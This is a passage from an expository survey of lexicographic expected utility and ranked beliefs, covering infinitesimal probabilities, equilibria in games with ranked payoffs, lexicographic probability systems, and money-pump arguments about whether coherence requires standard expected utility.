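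Countable additivity is harder to define with infinitesimals. The sums ½, ¾, ⅞, … approach 1, but 1 is not their least upper bound, because 1 − ε is smaller than 1 and still greater than all of them when ε is a positive infinitesimal. Halpern avoids the problem by taking limits separately for each power of ε. Pedersen and Alexander require only finite additivity and allow any set of states. They prove that expected values in some ordered number system extending the reals can represent any complete ranking of gambles that passes their coherence test, provided the set of gambles includes all constant ones and is closed under addition and multiplication by real numbers. They also show that any coherent ranking, even an incomplete one, can be extended to a larger set of gambles without losing coherence.

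### Ranking values as well as beliefs

So far in this section, each outcome has had a real-valued utility. Fishburn and LaValle rank both values and beliefs, and they replace each state's probability with a matrix. Suppose survival is level 1, money is level 2, and the states are heads and tails on a coin toss. The matrix for heads could have ½ and ⅓ on its diagonal, and the matrix for tails ½ and ⅔, with zeros elsewhere. Given either result, the agent puts survival first and money second, as state independence requires. But the agent treats heads and tails as equally likely when survival is at stake, and tails as twice as likely as heads when only money is. No single number can be this agent's probability of heads. A nonzero entry below the diagonal would also let level-1 utility in that state help break ties at level 2.

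In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond derives a different combination from behaviour in decision trees. The first three axioms require that the agent can make a choice at every decision point in every finite tree, that this choice does not depend on earlier parts of the tree, and that the lotteries the agent ends up choosing depend only on which lotteries the tree makes available. They imply completeness, transitivity and independence. If trees could include zero-probability branches, the same axioms would imply that the agent is indifferent between everything, so Hammond gives every branch a positive probability, which may be infinitesimal.

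The fourth axiom, refinement, concerns a simplified version of each tree, made by rounding all probabilities to the nearest real number and deleting branches whose probability rounds to zero. Any choice acceptable in the original tree must also be acceptable at the same point in the simplified one. The agent therefore compares the real parts of two lotteries first, considers chances of order ε only if those parts are equally good, considers chances of order ε² only if there is still a tie, and so on. A fifth axiom requires continuity for trees with ordinary probabilities, and gives the agent a single real-valued utility function. Hammond admits that the reasons for this axiom are "not entirely clear" in decisions by one person.

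Without the fifth axiom, values can be ranked as well. Suppose the agent who will not risk death for a dollar obeys the first four axioms and is offered a gamble that gives death with infinitesimal probability ε and the dollar otherwise. When ε is rounded to zero, the gamble gives the dollar for certain, which is better than nothing, so the agent must accept it. This agent refuses every real-valued risk of death for the dollar but accepts every infinitesimal one. The refinement axiom gives the ranking of beliefs priority over the ranking of values.

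The theory in Hammond's 1997 paper allows finer trade-offs at first, because utilities and probabilities come from the same number system. Suppose death has utility 0, getting nothing has utility 1 and getting the dollar has utility 1 + ε, where ε is a positive infinitesimal. The agent then accepts a risk of death of ε² to get the dollar, refuses a risk of 2ε, and is indifferent at a risk of exactly ε/(1 + ε). The agent violates the Archimedean axiom for ordinary lotteries but satisfies its counterpart for lotteries with infinitesimal chances.

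Such lotteries also restore the roulette yardstick from the previous section, because a wheel with an infinitesimal chance of winning can be exactly as good as a bet on an edge of the die. The agent's probabilities are therefore unique, unlike those of Blume and colleagues. This precision requires the agent to distinguish between all infinitesimal chances. Since a larger chance of a better lottery is always an improvement, someone who treated ε and 2ε as the same chance would have to be indifferent between all lotteries. It is hard to see how actual choices could reveal such a distinction.

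Hammond then adds an axiom that makes utilities real-valued again, because he sees no good reason to depart from standard theory when the chances are known. An agent with a strict priority for survival would reject this axiom, because refusing to risk death for a dollar is a preference about known chances.

*Generalized Subjective Lexicographic Expected Utility Representation* (Cruz Sanchez, 2016) gives a version based on Savage's framework, with no roulette wheels and an infinite set of states. It allows infinitely many levels, even uncountably many, each with its own probability distribution and utility function. All the utility functions rank sure outcomes in the same order, but they can express different attitudes to risk. For example, an investor could be more cautious when considering a market collapse than in normal times. Although utilities can vary between levels, no outcome has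 strict priority over another, because a continuity axiom applies given each event.

The greater generality depends on stronger assumptions. Blume and colleagues derive the lexicographic order by weakening the Archimedean axiom, while Cruz Sanchez assumes that a suitable hierarchy of events exists and that the agent's overall preferences follow it lexicographically. Like Myerson's theory, Cruz Sanchez's also starts with a separate preference ranking for each event, but Cruz Sanchez shows that an observer could in principle infer these rankings from the agent's overall preferences by checking whether each preference still holds after small changes to the acts.

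## What happens to equilibrium in games?

Ranked utilities and ranked beliefs behave in much the same way when one person chooses alone, because both replace a single expected utility with a vector. In games, however, ranked utilities can leave no equilibrium, whereas with ranked beliefs every finite game still has at least one, and the ranking helps to discard implausible equilibria.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. A two-player game is zero-sum if player 2's utilities are the negatives of player 1's, at every level if the utilities have several levels. A maximin strategy maximizes player 1's guaranteed payoff, and a minimax strategy for player 2 minimizes the highest payoff player 1 can get. With scalar utilities, every finite zero-sum game has both kinds of strategy,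 and together they form an equilibrium.

### A thief and a guard

Robert Thrall co-edited the 1954 volume that contained Hausner's theorem, and wrote a chapter in it on applications. He concluded that "non-Archimedean utilities are perfectly satisfactory for game theory". Later works, including Luce and Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions*, repeated this claim. Fishburn had believed it himself, but refuted it in *On the foundations of game theory* (1971).

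His first counterexample has two players with two actions each. It fits a museum with rooms of different priority, a setting that Cococcioni, Fiaschi and Lambertini (2021), in *Non-Archimedean Zero-Sum Games*, suggest for games with ranked payoffs. A thief can go to the gallery for a painting or to the entrance hall for the cash box, and a guard can watch one of the two rooms. The thief puts paintings strictly before cash, and the guard's preferences are the reverse of the thief's. The thief's utilities are:

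| | Guard in hall (p) | Guard in gallery (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Thief in gallery (a) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Thief in hall (1 − a) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

If the thief goes to the gallery with probability a and the guard watches the hall with probability p, the thief's expected utilities are (ap, (1 − a)(1 − p)).

No pair (a, p) is an equilibrium. If p is positive, however small, the thief has some chance of getting a painting, so the thief must always go to the gallery (a = 1). But the guard's only best reply to that is p = 0. If p is zero, the thief can't get a painting and should always go for the cash (a = 0). But then the guard's only best reply is to always watch the hall (p = 1).

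The thief has no maximin strategy either. If the thief goes to the gallery with probability a > 0, the guard's best reply is to stay there, which leaves the thief with (0, 1 − a). The thief therefore wants a to be as small as possible while still positive, but there is no smallest positive a. At a = 0, the guard moves to the hall and the thief gets (0, 0).

The guard does have a minimax strategy, which is to always watch the gallery and give up the cash box. If p is positive, the thief can get (p, 0), which is lexicographically greater than (0, 1), the most the thief can get when p is zero. This strategy is still not part of an equilibrium, because the thief's best response is to go to the hall, and the guard would then prefer to be there too.

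In this game the thief can guarantee (0, 0.999) by choosing a = 0.001, and the guard can hold the thief to (0, 1). The thief can make the gap between these as small as they like. Fishburn gives a second example in which no strategies can narrow the gap. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to match player 2 at level 1 and prefers heads at level 2. If a and p are their probabilities of heads, player 1's utilities are (ap + (1 − a)(1 − p), a). Both players have optimal strategies, with a = ½ and p = ½. Player 1's strategy guarantees (½, ½), but player 2's only holds player 1 to (½, 1). At a = p = ½, player 1 gains at level 2 by always playing heads, since the chance of a match stays at one half. Player 2 can then avoid every match by playing tails. In a third example, which has three levels, neither player has an optimal strategy.

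Some of the standard theory carries over. Fishburn proves that if an equilibrium exists, its strategies are maximin and minimax. If there are several, they are interchangeable (player 1's strategy from one and player 2's from another also form an equilibrium) and equivalent (all give the same utilities). The usual proof still works because it requires only that the order of utilities be complete and transitive, not that utilities be single numbers. Let (x, y) and (x*, y*) be equilibria. Player 2 cannot gain by switching from y to y* in the first, so u(x, y*) ≥ u(x, y), and player 1 cannot gain by switching from x to x*, so u(x, y) ≥ u(x*, y). The same reasoning about the second equilibrium gives u(x*, y) ≥ u(x*, y*) ≥ u(x, y*). The chain begins and ends with u(x, y*), so all four utilities are equal.

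### Why the equilibrium disappears

Each player has a best reply to any given strategy, but best replies can change abruptly. The usual proof that equilibria exist requires that if a sequence of strategies approaches a limit, and best replies to them also approach a limit, then the second limit is a best reply to the first. This requirement fails in the museum example, because the gallery is the thief's only best reply to every positive p, but the hall is the only best reply to p = 0. With scalar utilities, a player who switches from one action to another passes through a point of indifference, where every mixture of the two is a best reply. Here the two actions tie at level 1 when p = 0, but level 2 breaks the tie.

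A large finite weight brings the point of indifference back. Suppose a painting is worth 1/ε cash boxes, where ε is a small positive real number. The thief then maximizes

ap + ε(1 − a)(1 − p).

The thief is indifferent between the rooms when p = ε(1 − p), and the guard is indifferent when a = ε(1 − a), so the equilibrium is a = p = ε/(1 + ε). If a painting is worth 99 cash boxes, the thief goes to the gallery 1% of the time and the guard watches the hall 1% of the time. Both probabilities approach zero as ε shrinks, but (0, 0) is not an equilibrium of the lexicographic game, because the guard would move to the hall. Some finite weight always reproduces a strict priority on a finite menu, but mixed strategies make the menu infinite. This game has an equilibrium for every finite weight but no equilibrium under the strict priority.

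How common the problem is depends on how often players need to mix. Lahiri (2026), in *Pair-valued bi-matrix games and lexicographic equilibrium strategy profiles*, gives an exact condition for two-level games, including those that are not zero-sum. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if and only if it is one at level 1 and no action that ties with a player's strategy at level 1 does better at level 2. An equilibrium in which each player has a uniquely best action at level 1 therefore remains an equilibrium whatever the level-2 utilities are. A mixed equilibrium is easily lost, because a player who mixes two actions must find them equally good at both levels. In Lahiri's example, which is close to Fishburn's second game, player 2 has only one probability to set. Level 1 fixes it at one half, so player 2 cannot change it to make player 1 indifferent at level 2 as well.

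Fishburn concluded that game theory without the Archimedean axiom is "rather barren". That seems too harsh for games whose level-1 equilibria don't involve mixing, but it is hard to dispute for zero-sum games, where mixing is often essential.

### Mixing with infinitesimal probabilities

If ε is a positive infinitesimal and players can use infinitesimal probabilities, the same calculation as before gives a = p = ε/(1 + ε) as an equilibrium of the museum game. But the players must maximize the single number ap + ε(1 − a)(1 − p). If they still compared levels one at a time, even an infinitesimal chance of a painting would outweigh the cash, and the thief would again go to the gallery. Using a single number therefore slightly weakens the priority of paintings over cash, because every real-valued chance of a painting still outweighs the cash but an infinitesimal chance may not. The equilibrium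 also depends on the infinitesimal chosen. Replacing ε with 5ε doesn't change choices between ordinary lotteries, but in this game it makes each player about five times as likely to choose the less likely room.

Such equilibria can be computed with the simplex algorithm, which solves the linear programs for ordinary zero-sum games. The algorithm uses only arithmetic and comparisons, which also work for numbers with infinitesimal parts. Cococcioni and colleagues adapted it, and their version took about two minutes to solve a game with 60 actions per player and random payoffs with four infinitesimal terms. In rock-paper-scissors, changing one payoff from −1 to −1 − ε shifts the equilibrium probabilities only infinitesimally. One player's probabilities become about ⅓ − ε/9, ⅓ and ⅓ + ε/9.

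The effect can be larger when level 1 has many equilibria. In another of their games, one player has four actions and infinitely many optimal strategies, including (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0). Adding infinitesimal payoffs moved the solution to within an infinitesimal of (⅖, ⅕, 0, ⅖), which is also optimal at level 1. The infinitesimal payoffs thus broke the tie among the level 1 optimal strategies, as lower-level payoffs should.

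How a player would follow such a strategy is less clear. No coin or random number generator gives an outcome an infinitesimal probability. Rounding the thief's and guard's probabilities to the nearest real number gives (0, 0), where the guard would want to change strategy.

### Ranked beliefs about an opponent

Blume and colleagues take the other route in the second of their 1991 papers. Each player has an ordinary scalar utility and an LPS over the other players' actions. The first distribution is the player's main theory of how the others will play, and later ones cover what would happen if that theory were wrong. A lexicographic Nash equilibrium consists of a strategy and an LPS for each player, subject to two conditions:

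1. If one player's first distribution gives an action of another player positive probability, that action must be optimal for the other player, given the other player's own LPS.
2. Each player's first distribution must match the strategies that the others actually use.

Letting players hold beliefs in the form of a lexicographic probability system (LPS) does not by itself change which strategies are in equilibrium. Any Nash equilibrium still qualifies if each player has a one-level LPS, so the existence problem does not arise. The later levels matter once full support is required, meaning that every action must have positive probability at some level. Full support guarantees admissibility, as it does in decisions by one person, so no player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

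Game theorists had been excluding such strategies by another method. Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium, from 1975, allows for small probabilities of mistakes, called trembles. An equilibrium is perfect if some sequence of strategies approaches it in which every action always has positive probability, and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to the other players' strategies at every point in the sequence. Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, also requires more harmful mistakes to be much rarer than less harmful ones. Along the sequence, if one action is worse than another for a player, its probability is at most a fraction of the other's, and this fraction shrinks to zero.

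Blume and colleagues show that trembles and LPSs are interchangeable when there are finitely many actions. An LPS with two levels gives the sequence (1 − r)p₁ + rp₂ as r shrinks to zero. In the other direction, every sequence of distributions contains a subsequence of this nested form, for some LPS. For two players, this leads to the following results:

- An equilibrium is perfect if and only if some beliefs with full support make it a lexicographic Nash equilibrium.
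- It is proper if and only if those beliefs can also "respect preferences". This means that if one action is better than another for a player, the opponent must consider the better one infinitely more likely.

### Removing a dominated strategy

Their example shows both conditions at work. Ann chooses a row and Bob chooses a column, and each cell gives Ann's utility first.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
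| T | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| M | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

The game has three Nash equilibria: (T, L), (M, C) and (B, R). M weakly dominates T because it does equally well against L and better against C and R. Similarly, C weakly dominates L for Bob.

In (T, L), Ann's first distribution assigns probability 1 to L, so T and M both give her a utility of 1. Full support requires C and R to appear at some later level. Whichever appears first, M gives her 2 and T gives her 1, so she prefers M. No beliefs with full support can make T optimal, so the equilibrium is not perfect. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer who is certain of L would be indifferent between T and M, which is why (T, L) is a Nash equilibrium.

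(M, C) is perfect. Suppose Ann's LPS puts C first, then L, then R. Her utilities are (2, 1, 2) from M and (2, 0, 3) from B, so M is better than B at the second level. T is worse than both at the first level. The game is symmetric, so C is optimal for Bob if his LPS puts M first, then T, then B.

However, these beliefs don't respect preferences. Bob expects M, against which R gives him 2 and L gives him 1, so Ann should consider R infinitely more likely than L. If she does, she puts C first and R second in her LPS, and at the second level B gives her 3 and M gives her 2. She no longer wants to play M, so (M, C) is not proper. In (B, R), Ann can put R first, then C, then L. Her utilities are then (3, 2, 0) from B, (2, 2, 1) from M and (1, 1, 1) from T, so B is optimal. If Bob's beliefs mirror hers, each player's LPS ranks the opponent's actions by the opponent's own preferences, so this equilibrium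 is proper.

Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed in 1982, also uses an ordered list of hypotheses about how opponents play. In a sequential equilibrium, players turn to a later hypothesis only if their observations contradict the earlier ones. In a lexicographic Nash equilibrium, they always use the later hypotheses to break ties. Blume and colleagues point out that this is why a sequential equilibrium may include weakly dominated strategies, while a lexicographic one with full support cannot.

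### Why ranked beliefs do not destroy equilibria

Every finite game has a proper equilibrium, so some equilibrium satisfies both conditions on beliefs. Ann also breaks level-1 ties at level 2 in Fishburn's examples, but the result differs because payoffs fix the lower levels of utility in advance, whereas the lower levels of belief are part of the equilibrium and can adjust to support it.

The following variant of matching pennies is similar to an example that Blume and colleagues use to show that the supports sometimes have to overlap. Ann gets 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't, and Bob gets the opposite. Bob also has a third action, R, which always gives him −2. Against R, Ann gets 2 from heads and 0 from tails. Bob never plays R, so in equilibrium both players choose heads and tails with equal probability.

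Ann's first distribution over heads, tails and R is (½, ½, 0), under which her two actions tie. Her LPS needs a second level that includes R. If that level makes R certain, she strictly prefers heads, which upsets the equilibrium just as the fixed preference for heads did in Fishburn's second game. But her second distribution could also be (0, ½, ½). Heads then gives her −½ + 1 = ½ and tails gives her ½ + 0 = ½, so the tie and the equilibrium both remain. Requiring disjoint supports would rule out this distribution, because tails has positive probability at both levels.

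With three or more players, full support no longer guarantees a perfect equilibrium, only a Nash equilibrium in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. Ann and Bob might hold different theories about how Carol would err, or Ann might think that Bob's mistakes are correlated with Carol's. Trembles allow neither, because each player trembles independently and everyone faces the same trembles. Blume and colleagues therefore also require all the players' beliefs to come from a common LPS that satisfies strong independence, the product-based condition from the previous section. They admit that strong independence is "not totally compelling" as a principle of individual choice. But the weaker, preference-based kind does not suffice for proper equilibrium, and they note that the table they use to separate the two kinds of independence can be turned into a game that shows this.

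### Beliefs about an opponent's beliefs

Equilibrium assumes that the players' main theories about each other are correct. If we drop this assumption and Ann reasons only about Bob's rationality, one way to work out what she should do is iterated admissibility. This procedure deletes every weakly dominated strategy, then every strategy that is weakly dominated in the remaining game, and so on. In Ann and Bob's game with three actions each, the first round deletes T and L. M is then weakly dominated by B, and C by R, so only (B, R) is left.

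The case for deleting M depends on leaving L out, but admissibility forbids Ann to ignore L. As before, an LPS resolves the conflict, here by placing L after C and R. Ann then "assumes" that Bob is rational. *Characterizing Permissibility, Proper Rationalizability, and Iterated Admissibility by Incomplete Information* (2018) explains informally that this means she puts his good choices in front of his bad ones.

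Whether a choice is good for Bob depends on what he believes about Ann, including what he believes about her beliefs. Formal models use types to represent these beliefs about beliefs. Each of Bob's types has an LPS over Ann's actions and types, and each of Ann's types has an LPS over his. Adam Brandenburger, Amanda Friedenberg and Jerome Keisler used such a model in 2008 to derive iterated admissibility from assumptions about rationality.

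The result depends on which types the model contains. Suppose it contains only one type of Bob, whose beliefs put M first, then T, then B, so C is his only good choice. R is then as irrational as L, and Ann may put L ahead of it. If she also has only one type, with beliefs that mirror Bob's, each assumes that the other is rational, each assumes that the other assumes this, and so on. Yet they play M and C, which iterated admissibility deletes. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler avoid this with a "complete" structure, in which all types are possible. *Characterizing Permissibility, Proper Rationalizability, and Iterated Admissibility by Incomplete Information* uses finite models with an added requirement. If a choice would be optimal for some suitably rational type of Bob, even one outside the model, Ann must consider possible some type for which it is optimal. R is optimal for a Bob who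 expects B, so she must consider possible some type for which R is optimal.

Catonini and De Vito (2023), in *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*, replace the notion of assumption with one they call cautious belief. They recover iterated admissibility in a sufficiently rich ("terminal") structure, but in an arbitrary structure they get only what Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler called self-admissible sets. Roughly, each strategy in such a set is undominated both in the full game and when the opponent uses only strategies in the set. M and C alone form such a set. Halpern and Pass (2009), in *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, avoid the need for a complete structure with a characterization that uses only standard probability. They also define a stronger notion of admissibility, under which all a player knows about the others is that they satisfy the appropriate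 rationality assumptions. If their characterization holds, LPSs are a convenient way to justify iterated admissibility, but not the only one.

LPSs also cause a technical problem in models of beliefs about beliefs. Many different LPSs represent the same preferences, so a model may contain uncountably many versions of Bob with identical preferences, as Lee points out in *Non-Redundant Borel Space of Lexicographic Expected Utility Preferences* (2012). Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler require the levels of an LPS to have disjoint supports, so that later levels can serve as beliefs after a surprise. But Ann can satisfy this requirement by putting one version of Bob at level 1 and an indistinguishable version at level 2, like the honest and dishonest heads in the coin example. Lee proves that exactly one LPS can be selected for each preference ranking in a mathematically well-behaved way,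 even with uncountably many states, so a model of higher-order beliefs need not contain these duplicates.

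## Can an agent with strict priorities be exploited?

An exploiter makes the agent a series of offers chosen to take advantage of its preferences, whereas an opponent in a game acts at the same time as the agent. Coherence arguments for the axioms of expected utility rely on such an exploiter. They are meant to show that an agent who violates a given axiom will end up, through its own choices, with a result it considers worse than another it could have had.

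The best-known exploitation arguments describe money pumps. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a money pump as a case in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which offers were coming. More generally, a plan is dominated if another available plan is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

The agent that treats small differences in safety as ties can be exploited if it judges each offer separately. Its three options were A (safety 0.990, reward 1), B (0.986, 2) and C (0.982, 3), and it prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Suppose it holds A, and an exploiter offers B for A, then C for B, then A for C at a fee of 0.1 units of reward. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with A minus the fee. An agent that looks ahead stops at B, because it can see that accepting C would lead to A minus the fee, which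 it likes less than B.

In Gustafsson's version, the exploiter therefore asks for the fee first, offering to leave the agent with A and make no further offers in return for 0.1 units of reward. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers C for A, and if it refuses again, B for A. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer. It would take B over A there, so the second offer is a choice between C and B, and it would take C. The first offer is then a choice between A minus the fee and C. The agent prefers A minus the fee, because C is less safe by more than the tolerance, so it pays. It could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

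Agents who violate independence can be exploited in a similar way. The agent with a 1% limit on risk prefers a safe job paying $1,000 to a job paying $10,000 with a 1.2% risk of death, but reverses this preference if it will work only when a fair coin lands heads. Before the toss, an exploiter offers to commit it to the dangerous job if the coin lands heads, for a $100 fee up front. The agent knows that after heads it would choose the safe job. Signing gives a 0.6% risk and an expected $4,900, while waiting gives no risk and an expected $500, so it signs. But it could have had the same risk without the fee by waiting and taking the dangerous job after heads.

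### Why the usual pumps fail

A strict priority between exact expected utilities has neither weakness. In a finite decision tree, the agent chooses at some points and chance decides at others, with known positive probabilities. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice point it might reach, so each plan yields a lottery. If the agent works backwards from the end of any such tree, choosing the best branch at each choice point, the resulting plan is at least as good, judged from the start, as every other plan in the tree.

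The proof is by induction on the size of the tree. The claim is trivial for the smallest trees, where there is nothing left to decide. Now suppose the claim holds for every branch leading out of some point.

- At a chance point, any plan is a mixture of plans for the separate branches. Replace the plan for one branch with the best plan for that branch. By independence, the mixture does not get worse. Do the same for each remaining branch, and by transitivity the final mixture is at least as good as the original.
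- At a choice point, any plan begins by taking one branch. It can be no better than the best plan for that branch, which is no better than the best plan for the branch the agent picks. By transitivity, the agent's plan is at least as good.

Completeness and transitivity guarantee that a best branch exists, since there are finitely many. The proof never uses the Archimedean axiom.

For example, suppose an agent puts survival first and expected pay second. It can accept a fixed contract, F, with a survival probability of 0.995 and pay of $40, or wait for a coin toss. After heads it must choose between P (0.990, $100) and Q (0.992, $20), and after tails between R (1, $10) and S (1, $30). Working backwards, it would pick Q after heads, because Q is safer, and S after tails, because R and S are equally safe and S pays more. Waiting is then worth (0.996, $25), which beats the contract. The tree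 contains five plans:

| Plan | Survival | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then Q or S | 0.996 | $25 |
| Wait, then Q or R | 0.996 | $15 |
| Wait, then P or S | 0.995 | $65 |
| Wait, then P or R | 0.995 | $55 |
| Accept F | 0.995 | $40 |

The first row is the agent's plan, and the agent would also choose it from the whole table at the start. An exploiter cannot sell this agent a commitment, because the agent will not make any later choice that it would now like to prevent. The agent also will not pay a fee for something it could keep without paying, because adding the fee to a plan leaves it equally good at level 1 but makes it worse at level 2.

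The same conclusion follows from replacing the strict priority with a finite weight. A finite tree contains finitely many plans, even counting the partial plans that start from later points. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer with some finite weight on level 1 would therefore rank all of them exactly as the lexicographic agent does and make the same choices throughout. Any finite tree that exploited the lexicographic agent would also exploit this maximizer.

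Hammond argues in the opposite direction, from behaviour in decision trees to the axioms. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a forum post on Hammond's framework, notes that the framework assumes without argument that the agent's rule may accept several options at a choice point but must always accept at least one. Someone who doubts completeness might start by questioning these assumptions.

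### Paying a high price is not being pumped

The agent's plan in the table may still look foolish. The agent gives up $40 of expected pay to raise its chance of survival by one in a thousand, and it would give up $40 million just as readily. A seller who knows this can take nearly everything the agent owns. The seller charges half of the agent's savings for a device that lowers the risk of death by one in a million, then half of what remains for a second device, and so on.

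The agent ends up poor, but each purchase raised its chance of survival, which it ranks above money, and it would make the same purchases again if it knew the whole sequence in advance. The victim of a money pump ends up with what it started with, minus a fee, and agrees that another available plan was better. The seller cannot bring this agent back to where it started, because it will never trade back any of the chance of survival it has bought.

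This defends the agent only against the charge of inconsistency. The agent is still very easy to take advantage of in the everyday sense. The seller only needs a device that the agent thinks is slightly more likely to help than to harm, even if it doesn't work. The seller then profits from the problem of crowding out.

The proof also covers only finite trees. If the seller can make endless offers to halve the remaining risk, each for another dollar, the agent never has a reason to stop buying. But ordinary maximizers have trouble with endless offers too. If a prize grows by a dollar each day and waiting has no downside, an ordinary maximizer will never take it.

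### Gustafsson's argument for continuity

Gustafsson's full money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence build on one another in that order, and the argument for continuity relies on all three axioms.

Given those axioms, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C can violate continuity in only two ways. Either B is better than every mixture of A and C, however unlikely C is, or every mixture is better than B, however unlikely A is. Completeness rules out mixtures that the agent cannot compare with B. If the agent is indifferent between B and some mixture, continuity holds, because independence makes a mixture with slightly more of A better than B and a mixture with slightly less of A worse than B.

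An agent who will not risk death for a dollar is of the first kind, with A as the dollar, B as nothing and C as death. Gustafsson calls the scheme against such agents the Lexi-Pessimist Pump. It has four steps:

1. The agent prefers the dollar to nothing, so it should also prefer the dollar minus some fixed fee, say ten cents, to nothing.
2. Nothing is better than any gamble between the dollar and death. By transitivity, 90 cents for certain is better than any such gamble too.
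3. Suppose the agent holds a gamble that gives death with a tiny probability and the dollar otherwise. An exploiter offers to replace it with a certain dollar for ten cents, and the agent accepts.
4. The agent accepts however small the risk is. As the risk shrinks towards zero, the gamble becomes almost certain to give the dollar anyway, but the exploiter still collects ten cents.

The Lexi-Optimist Pump applies to the second kind of violation. Suppose someone thinks that any chance of an infinitely good afterlife is better than $100, even if they get nothing otherwise. This person would pay $50 for such a chance even if it were so small that they would almost certainly get nothing in return.

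The agent does not suffer a sure loss in either case, so Gustafsson needs a new principle, Limit Unexploitability. It forbids paying a fixed amount when, apart from the payment, the result is arbitrarily likely to be the same as if the agent had walked away. Gustafsson finds this principle compelling, though he grants that it may be less plausible than the weaker one behind ordinary money pumps. He also acknowledges that the weaker principle is not enough to defend continuity. His example is Stochastic Leximin, which compares two lotteries at the worst outcome whose probability differs between them. It violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms, and no money pump can lead an agent who follows it to a sure loss.

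"Almost a money pump" is therefore a large concession. For any particular risk, the agent in the first scheme buys something it prefers, and there is no other plan on offer that it would prefer. The trade looks suspicious only across a series of schemes with ever smaller risks, because the fee does not shrink along with the risk. But violating continuity means exactly this, so an agent who rejects the axiom has no independent reason to accept Limit Unexploitability. By the argument from finite weights, the agent acts in each single scheme exactly like some ordinary expected utility maximizer who values life very highly, which is why Gustafsson could not have found anything stronger within a finite tree.

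The two schemes also differ in how convincing they are. Paying ten cents to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death seems quite sensible, and paying the same to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk seems odd only after some thought. Paying $50 for a one-in-a-trillion chance of heaven seems odd immediately. Gustafsson replies that anyone who appeals to infinite differences in value should be willing to pay any finite amount for such a chance, which "seems fanatic". In a footnote, however, he grants that infinite differences may be precisely what would justify this behaviour. He adds that his argument is compelling if the agent has no rationally permissible infinite differences in preference, but whether such differences are permissible was the original question.

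### Is there a coherence theorem?

Some writers on advanced AI go further. They claim there are theorems showing that an agent is liable to follow dominated plans unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. They conclude that a sufficiently capable system, which would avoid such plans, will be an expected-utility maximizer.

Critics reply that no theorem proves this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive a utility function from axioms and don't involve dominated plans. Dutch book theorems, which concern bettors who accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, restrict degrees of belief but not preferences. The complete class theorem from statistics does concern dominated plans, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

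Money-pump arguments need further assumptions, and the critics particularly attack those used to argue for completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between an heirloom and a painting, and still has none when the heirloom comes with the loss of a dollar. It might swap the heirloom for the painting, and then the painting for the heirloom minus a dollar. But it can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, because it doesn't prefer the heirloom minus a dollar to the painting. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms depend on completeness, so if completeness is in doubt, they are too.

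Defenders reply that any plain-English statement of a theorem omits some premises, and that omitting completeness was harmless. Another reply is that an agent who follows the policy gradually fills in its missing preferences, and that in a world full of chance events it would have to fill them in beforehand or risk a dominated plan. The critics respond that completeness was a large part of what the theorems were supposed to establish, and that an agent who can predict its later choices can account for them without filling any gaps. The critics seem to be right about the existence of a theorem, and the defenders mostly dispute how much the omission matters.

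A lexicographic agent has complete preferences, so this dispute does not affect it. It is also a simpler counterexample to the strong claim, because it never follows a dominated plan in a finite tree even though no real-valued expected utility represents its preferences. Even someone who accepts all of Gustafsson's full money pumps cannot derive standard expected utility from them.

People have also asked whether coherence excludes lexicographic preferences. One answer is that it does not, because they are the limit of ordinary preferences as the weight on level 1 grows. Another is that an agent for whom deliberation takes effort would want to drop every level but the first. This might save effort, but the agent would then be indifferent to losing level-2 goods for nothing, whereas the original agent would avoid that loss whenever it could do so without giving up anything at level 1.

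### De Finetti's test without fair prices

Pedersen and Alexander replace trees and sequences of offers with a single test. A gamble assigns a number to each state, in units of a utility scale fixed in advance. An agent who likes gamble f at least as much as gamble g is willing to give up g in exchange for f. Take finitely many exchanges that the agent accepts, f₁ for g₁ up to fₙ for gₙ, multiply each by a positive number cᵢ, and add them up. The preferences are incoherent if, for some such package, the total given up, Σcᵢgᵢ, is at least as large in every state as the total received, Σcᵢfᵢ, and one of two further conditions holds:

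- the agent would refuse to reverse at least one of the exchanges, or
- the total given up dominates the total received.

The first condition applies to cyclic preferences. If an agent strictly prefers f to g, g to h and h to f, the three exchanges together leave its holdings unchanged, and it would refuse to reverse any of them. The second condition depends on the meaning of "dominates". De Finetti's test requires a loss of at least some fixed amount in every state. A stricter test also counts weak dominance, where the agent loses in at least one state and gains in none.

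The earlier agent, who assigns probability zero to a die landing on an edge, would give away a ticket that pays $1 if it does. This agent fails only the stricter test. On that test, an ordinary maximizer that assigns probability zero to a possible outcome does worse than an agent with ranked beliefs.

An agent with an LPS passes even the stricter test, provided every state has positive probability at some level. Each exchange leaves the agent's vector of expected utilities at least as high as before, so the total received ranks at least as high as the total given up, and strictly higher if any exchange was a strict improvement. If the total given up is at least as large as the total received in every state, its expected utility is at least as high at every level, so no exchange can have been a strict improvement. The total given up also can't be larger in some state, because that state has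 positive probability at some level and the total given up would then rank strictly higher.

By Pedersen and Alexander's representation theorem, every complete and coherent ranking can be represented by an expectation in some extension of the reals. Conversely, an agent's preferences are coherent if such an expectation represents them and gives each gamble a higher value than any gamble it dominates in the chosen sense.

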